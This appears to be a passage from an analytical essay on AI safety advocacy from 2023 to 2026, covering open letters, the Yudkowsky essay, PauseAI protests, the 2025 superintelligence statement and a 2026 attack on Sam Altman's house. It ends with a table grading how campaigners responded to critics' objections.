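In its press release, the center also said that the world must address the harm AI was already doing. Soon afterwards it endorsed several policies that AI ethics researchers favoured and said it hoped to build a broad coalition. These steps roughly matched what the ethics researchers had found missing from the pause letter, although the center did not present them as a response to those researchers.

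The signatures of company heads led to accusations of regulatory capture, the most common complaint when users of the technology site Hacker News discussed the statement. Defenders pointed out that most signatories were academics, who would gain nothing from rules that kept out start-ups. Someone replied that academics had their own reason to like a statement with no demands, since they could sign it and change nothing about their own work. Nobody has recorded whether the drafters discussed the risk of being accused of regulatory capture, so it would be unfair to say they considered it and went ahead anyway.

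### Staying bipartisan and non-violent

The Center for AI Policy made the best-documented efforts to avoid becoming partisan. Its 2025 bill was meant for Republicans, and its lobbyist advised endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties.

Other campaigners looked for messengers on both sides of US politics. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement against superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially every mental task) listed Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, near Susan Rice, who had worked for Barack Obama and Joe Biden. Glenn Beck also signed, two years after LessWrong users argued over whether anyone should go on his programme. The selection looks deliberate, but the institute may have wanted publicity as much as party balance. Here too, there is no established link between the choice and the earlier objections.

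Campaigners also used polls to show that their cause was popular. The institute reported that 64 percent of respondents agreed with its 2025 statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Readers cannot tell from the overall figure whether the parties agree. If the parties are equally large, support could be 64 percent in each, or 84 percent in one and 44 percent in the other.

Politicians were sometimes easier to approach than the early objectors had feared. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, three people at the campaign group ControlAI talked about extinction and still persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to support AI safety measures publicly. The post nevertheless recommends that campaigns aimed at the general public begin with something closer to people's lives.

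PauseAI "doesn't advocate for disruptions or violence", according to a heading in *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, The Inside View's interview with the head of the group's American branch. This position would please anyone who feared that activists would discredit the researchers, but protest groups have moral and legal reasons to adopt it whatever their critics think. It is another decision with no established link to the objections.

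### Yudkowsky's essay in Time

A week after the pause letter, Time published an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, and thought countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a sufficiently powerful AI under present conditions.

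The reaction inside the community was mixed. Scott Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky but thought his position was more coherent than the pause letter's. Years later, a commenter who was more sympathetic to the AI companies complained that Yudkowsky's plans ignored American politics and the difficulty of enforcing a worldwide ban. The commenter would have taken him more seriously if he had proposed a plan modelled on an existing agreement, such as the New START nuclear treaty.

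The essay also led at least one person to become a campaigner. John Sherman, a television and video producer in Baltimore who says he knew nothing about AI until a couple of years earlier, came across the essay and now runs two organisations that warn the public about extinction. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* tells his story. None of this shows whether the essay gained more support than it lost, because people it put off would have had little reason to write about it.

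Yudkowsky did not moderate his message. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called their later book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By then he had almost certainly heard the warnings that talk of extinction would make the community look crazy, so the book is a clearer example than the essay of him going ahead despite an objection.

### Elmore's case for protest

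Holly Elmore set aside more objections than almost anyone, after answering most of them in writing. She had a doctorate in evolutionary biology and a job at a think tank, and had not worked on AI safety before the pause letter. Polls after the letter changed her mind, because most Americans seemed to want AI development to slow down. She had always heard that the community avoided the public because the public could not understand the problem. She thought public advocacy was the obvious next step, but her colleagues were less keen.

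In the Forum debate of September 2023, she divided the community's options into an "inside game", such as advising companies and officials, and an "outside game", such as protests. She thought the community was using only the first. Her model was the animal-welfare movement, in which the Good Food Institute celebrates the meat company Tyson's investment in meat alternatives while the Humane League campaigns against Tyson. In her experience, radical vegans made people more willing to listen to the reasonable ones.

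The comparison depends on how AI companies treat their critics. Many people feared that hostility from some members of the safety community would make the companies stop cooperating with all of it. Elmore expected it to make them more cooperative. Evaluators such as METR worried about losing access to new models, but she thought companies under enough public pressure might beg for an evaluation.

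Elmore's historical examples included votes for women, the prohibition of alcohol and the campaign against drunk driving. They show that advocacy can change laws, but not how often it does, since she picked campaigns that had succeeded. Prohibition also lasted just 13 years, though she claimed only that advocates had got what they wanted, not that it was good.

She took two of the objections to a pause seriously. The first was that AI might become a partisan issue. Her nightmare was that Trump would announce that he wanted to "Pause AI" and his opponents would start to favour faster development. She thought that AI would become political whatever the community did, and that the best protection was a movement with many kinds of people in it. The second was overhang. She conceded that it might conceivably make a pause too dangerous, but thought that governments could reduce the problem by raising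 the limit on training computation on a schedule.

She had less patience with people who wanted to wait. Some told her that protests would be much easier after a "warning shot", meaning an AI accident bad enough to frighten everyone. She replied that lasting movements need organisers in place before such an event, and that there might be no warning. In the interview she compared trying to time a pause perfectly to trying to brake just before a cliff without knowing where the edge is.

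In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) invited people to a peaceful demonstration outside Meta's office. She wanted Meta to stop publishing the weights of its models before it released more dangerous models, because anybody with the weights could strip out the safety measures.

The discussion under a copy of the announcement is a rare record of critics influencing a campaign while it was under way. One commenter disliked the claim that Meta's existing models were "fundamentally unsafe", because they seemed fairly harmless, and feared that safety advocates would spend the next decade explaining away false alarms. An experienced animal campaigner replied that the public hardly notices such distinctions, which matter much more in the text of a law. The organisers kept the claim.

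The same commenter objected to a second accusation, that Meta's models were not really open source, because it seemed to contradict the main demand. If Meta had responded by making its models fully open, the protesters would have been even more upset. The organisers overrode another criticism of their wording, but they agreed that this point was too subtle for a protest and removed it where they could.

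Even sympathetic people were cautious. One prospective marcher, whose work included grantmaking, was unsure whether the protest would do good. But this person was unlikely to want a job at an AI company or in government, so had less to lose than most colleagues.

Elmore counted 25 people at the protest. She told The Inside View that journalists showed far more interest than she had expected, almost more than she could handle. She suspected that many of them already had complaints about Meta and were glad of a story that let them air those complaints. Her second protest, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven around the world timed for the British AI summit, and it attracted less coverage than she had hoped. She concluded that a company made a clearer opponent than a government meeting in another country, and she planned to protest at OpenAI next.

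Each event cost about $2,000 besides Elmore's salary, although someone pointed out that the protesters bore most of the cost. Press coverage is a limited measure of success, and Elmore did not claim that Meta had changed anything. The protest was also a weak test of whether protesting would lose the community allies, since none of Meta's leaders had signed the extinction statement and the community had little goodwill there to lose. Several organisations told Elmore privately that confronting AI companies would hurt groups that needed good relations with them, but she carried on.

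### The superintelligence statement of 2025

The Future of Life Institute campaigned again in 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and keep it under control. More than 32,000 people had signed the call when Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about it in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

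The new demand avoided some weaknesses of the pause letter. It set conditions for ending the ban instead of an arbitrary six-month limit, and it did not cover ordinary AI systems. Mowshowitz, who signed it, thought the ban would hardly affect AI development for years if sceptics were right that superintelligence was far away. Critics had asked for changes like these in 2023, but the institute did not credit them.

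Mowshowitz had also come to regret welcoming the pause letter, which he had refused to sign. He now thought that it had weakened the extinction statement, and that for years opponents had used it to mock anyone worried about advanced AI, as if they all wanted an immediate pause. This is one writer's judgement, but he had no stake in the letter's failure and was correcting himself.

The most persistent objection to the 2025 statement was that nobody could tell what it would mean in practice. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that any concrete version would look much less attractive, because the proposed ban would fail without worldwide coordination, which might create a global body with dangerous powers. An OpenAI employee predicted that banning something without an agreed definition would produce bad laws and drive development into secrecy.

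Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had deliberately left the terms loose. He thought experts and legislators could settle the wording once there was political will for a ban. He gave the example of child labour, which people rightly wanted to ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The comparison is partly fair, but inspectors can find children in a factory more easily than they could tell superintelligence research from other AI research. Tegmark knew of the objection, answered it and overrode it.

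Tegmark also welcomed the division that the new statement caused. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025) described one camp that wanted to race to superintelligence safely and another that did not want to race at all. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the statement, and none did, though Altman and Amodei had both signed the earlier one on extinction. An employee of one leading company told Tegmark he would have signed if he had not feared for his career. Tegmark offered to let such people make their signatures conditional on a chosen number of colleagues signing too.

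Many readers disliked how Tegmark's post divided people into two camps, those who want to prevent superintelligence and those who want to build it first. One thought the post's title encouraged the polarization it claimed to describe. Another complained that Tegmark had left out an ordinary position, which was to seek worldwide coordination, prepare for a race in case that failed, and not expect a responsible company to stop alone. A follow-up post, *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, called the framing counterproductive. Supporters replied that the two camps have incompatible aims and that a vague alliance had hidden this.

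Some people shared the goal but refused to sign. One of them, who had signed in 2023, objected to the condition about public support because smallpox vaccination and seat belts had also been unpopular. The post *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* describes a separate text that its organisers circulated among alignment researchers, mostly outside the leading companies. Several of these researchers agreed with the text but declined to sign it.

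The two statements illustrate a trade-off between demanding something and winning broad support. Almost everyone could sign the 2023 statement because it committed nobody to anything. The 2025 statement made a real demand, which lost the campaigners the companies' support. But the companies also had far more money at stake by 2025, so the wording was not the only difference.

In July 2026, AI company employees signed a letter whose drafters had tried to get around this problem. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz observed that the drafters wrote of "pacing" development and avoided the word "pause". They asked for preparations for a later slowdown and did not spell out the full danger. Stephen Clare had recommended something similar in 2023, but only that similarity links his advice to the letter.

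### Raising the alarm before building a coalition

By 2026 some people thought the campaign had not been public enough. That March, protesters marched to Anthropic's San Francisco office to demand that companies agree to stop racing. A marcher's account, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, suggests that roughly 150 people took part. Transformer described the crowd as very earnest, mostly male and nearly all white, which is far from the broad movement Elmore had wanted.

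On 10 April somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence and intimidation. Most people in the AI world also condemned it, but many others on social media cheered it.

Transformer argued that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a coalition that could turn anger into political action. It said the community had spent years talking to experts and officials, and had given frightened or angry people no useful way to act. The article recommends an alliance with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First warned that Congress would write AI laws with whichever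 groups turned up.

One attack is very thin evidence for this. The suspect had found an organised, peaceful group and allegedly turned to violence anyway. The article also points out that climate activists have spread existential warnings for decades without the violence against oil executives that one might expect. Organising could be what keeps people peaceful, as the article suggests, or such warnings could rarely make anyone violent. A coalition that recruited more of the people who cheered might even find it harder to discourage attacks.

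Anton Leicht, who had opposed the data centre moratorium, rejected the proposed alliance for a different reason. He feared that a movement that took on every issue would drop existential risk, and that a badly run one would squander the experts' credibility. But existential risk already ranked last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll, so it may not have much public attention to lose. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain found that hearing about existential risk did not reduce concern about more immediate harms. The experiments did not test whether a coalition's leaders would keep both subjects among their demands when bargaining over a bill.

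The Center for AI Safety had already parted with Sherman, the video producer, over violent language, a little over two weeks after hiring him to direct its public engagement. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. The center said such statements did not reflect its values, and Sherman said he regretted the wording. This is one of the few cases in which a campaign group changed who spoke for it and publicly explained why.

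The table below covers these decisions and several others from the same years. The evidence is strong when a campaigner or a document links the decision to the objection, moderate when the link is partial, and weak when it is mostly guesswork. For decisions with no such link, the grade reflects how closely the decision fits the objection.

| Objection | Decision | Class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
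| Experts will not unite behind a list of demands | The extinction statement makes no policy demand | Heeded | Moderate |
| AI risk will become partisan | The extinction statement leaves out climate change | Unlinked | Weak |
| Advocates will look captured | Company heads sign the extinction statement | Unclassified | No record that the drafters discussed it |
| AI risk will become partisan | The Center for AI Policy rewrites its bill for Republicans | Heeded | Moderate |
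| AI risk will become partisan | The 2025 statement features signatories from both parties | Unlinked | Moderate |
| Activists will discredit researchers | PauseAI rejects disruption and violence | Unlinked | Weak |
| Talk of extinction sounds crazy | Yudkowsky repeats his message in a book | Overridden | Moderate |
| Confrontation will cost the community its allies | Elmore protests outside Meta | Overridden | Strong |
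| The protest's message contradicts itself | Organisers drop the complaint about open source | Heeded | Strong |
| A pause would create an overhang | Elmore continues to demand a pause | Overridden | Strong |
| A six-month limit is arbitrary | The 2025 statement sets conditions for ending a ban | Unlinked | Moderate |
| Vague demands become bad law | The 2025 statement leaves its terms undefined | Overridden | Strong |
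| "Pause" is a bad slogan | The employees' letter of 2026 speaks of pacing | Unlinked | Moderate |
| Violent language is dangerous | The Center for AI Safety parts with Sherman | Heeded | Strong |
| Newcomers will damage others' work | Wasil meets congressional staff | Overridden | Strong, but from his account alone |
| Readers may mistake responsible scaling policies for a substitute for regulation | METR edits its page | Heeded | Strong |
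| Rushed rules become bad law | Wiener narrows SB 1047 after criticism from Anthropic | Heeded | Strong |
| Ambitious rules give regulators too much power | Later state laws mostly require disclosure | Unlinked | Moderate |
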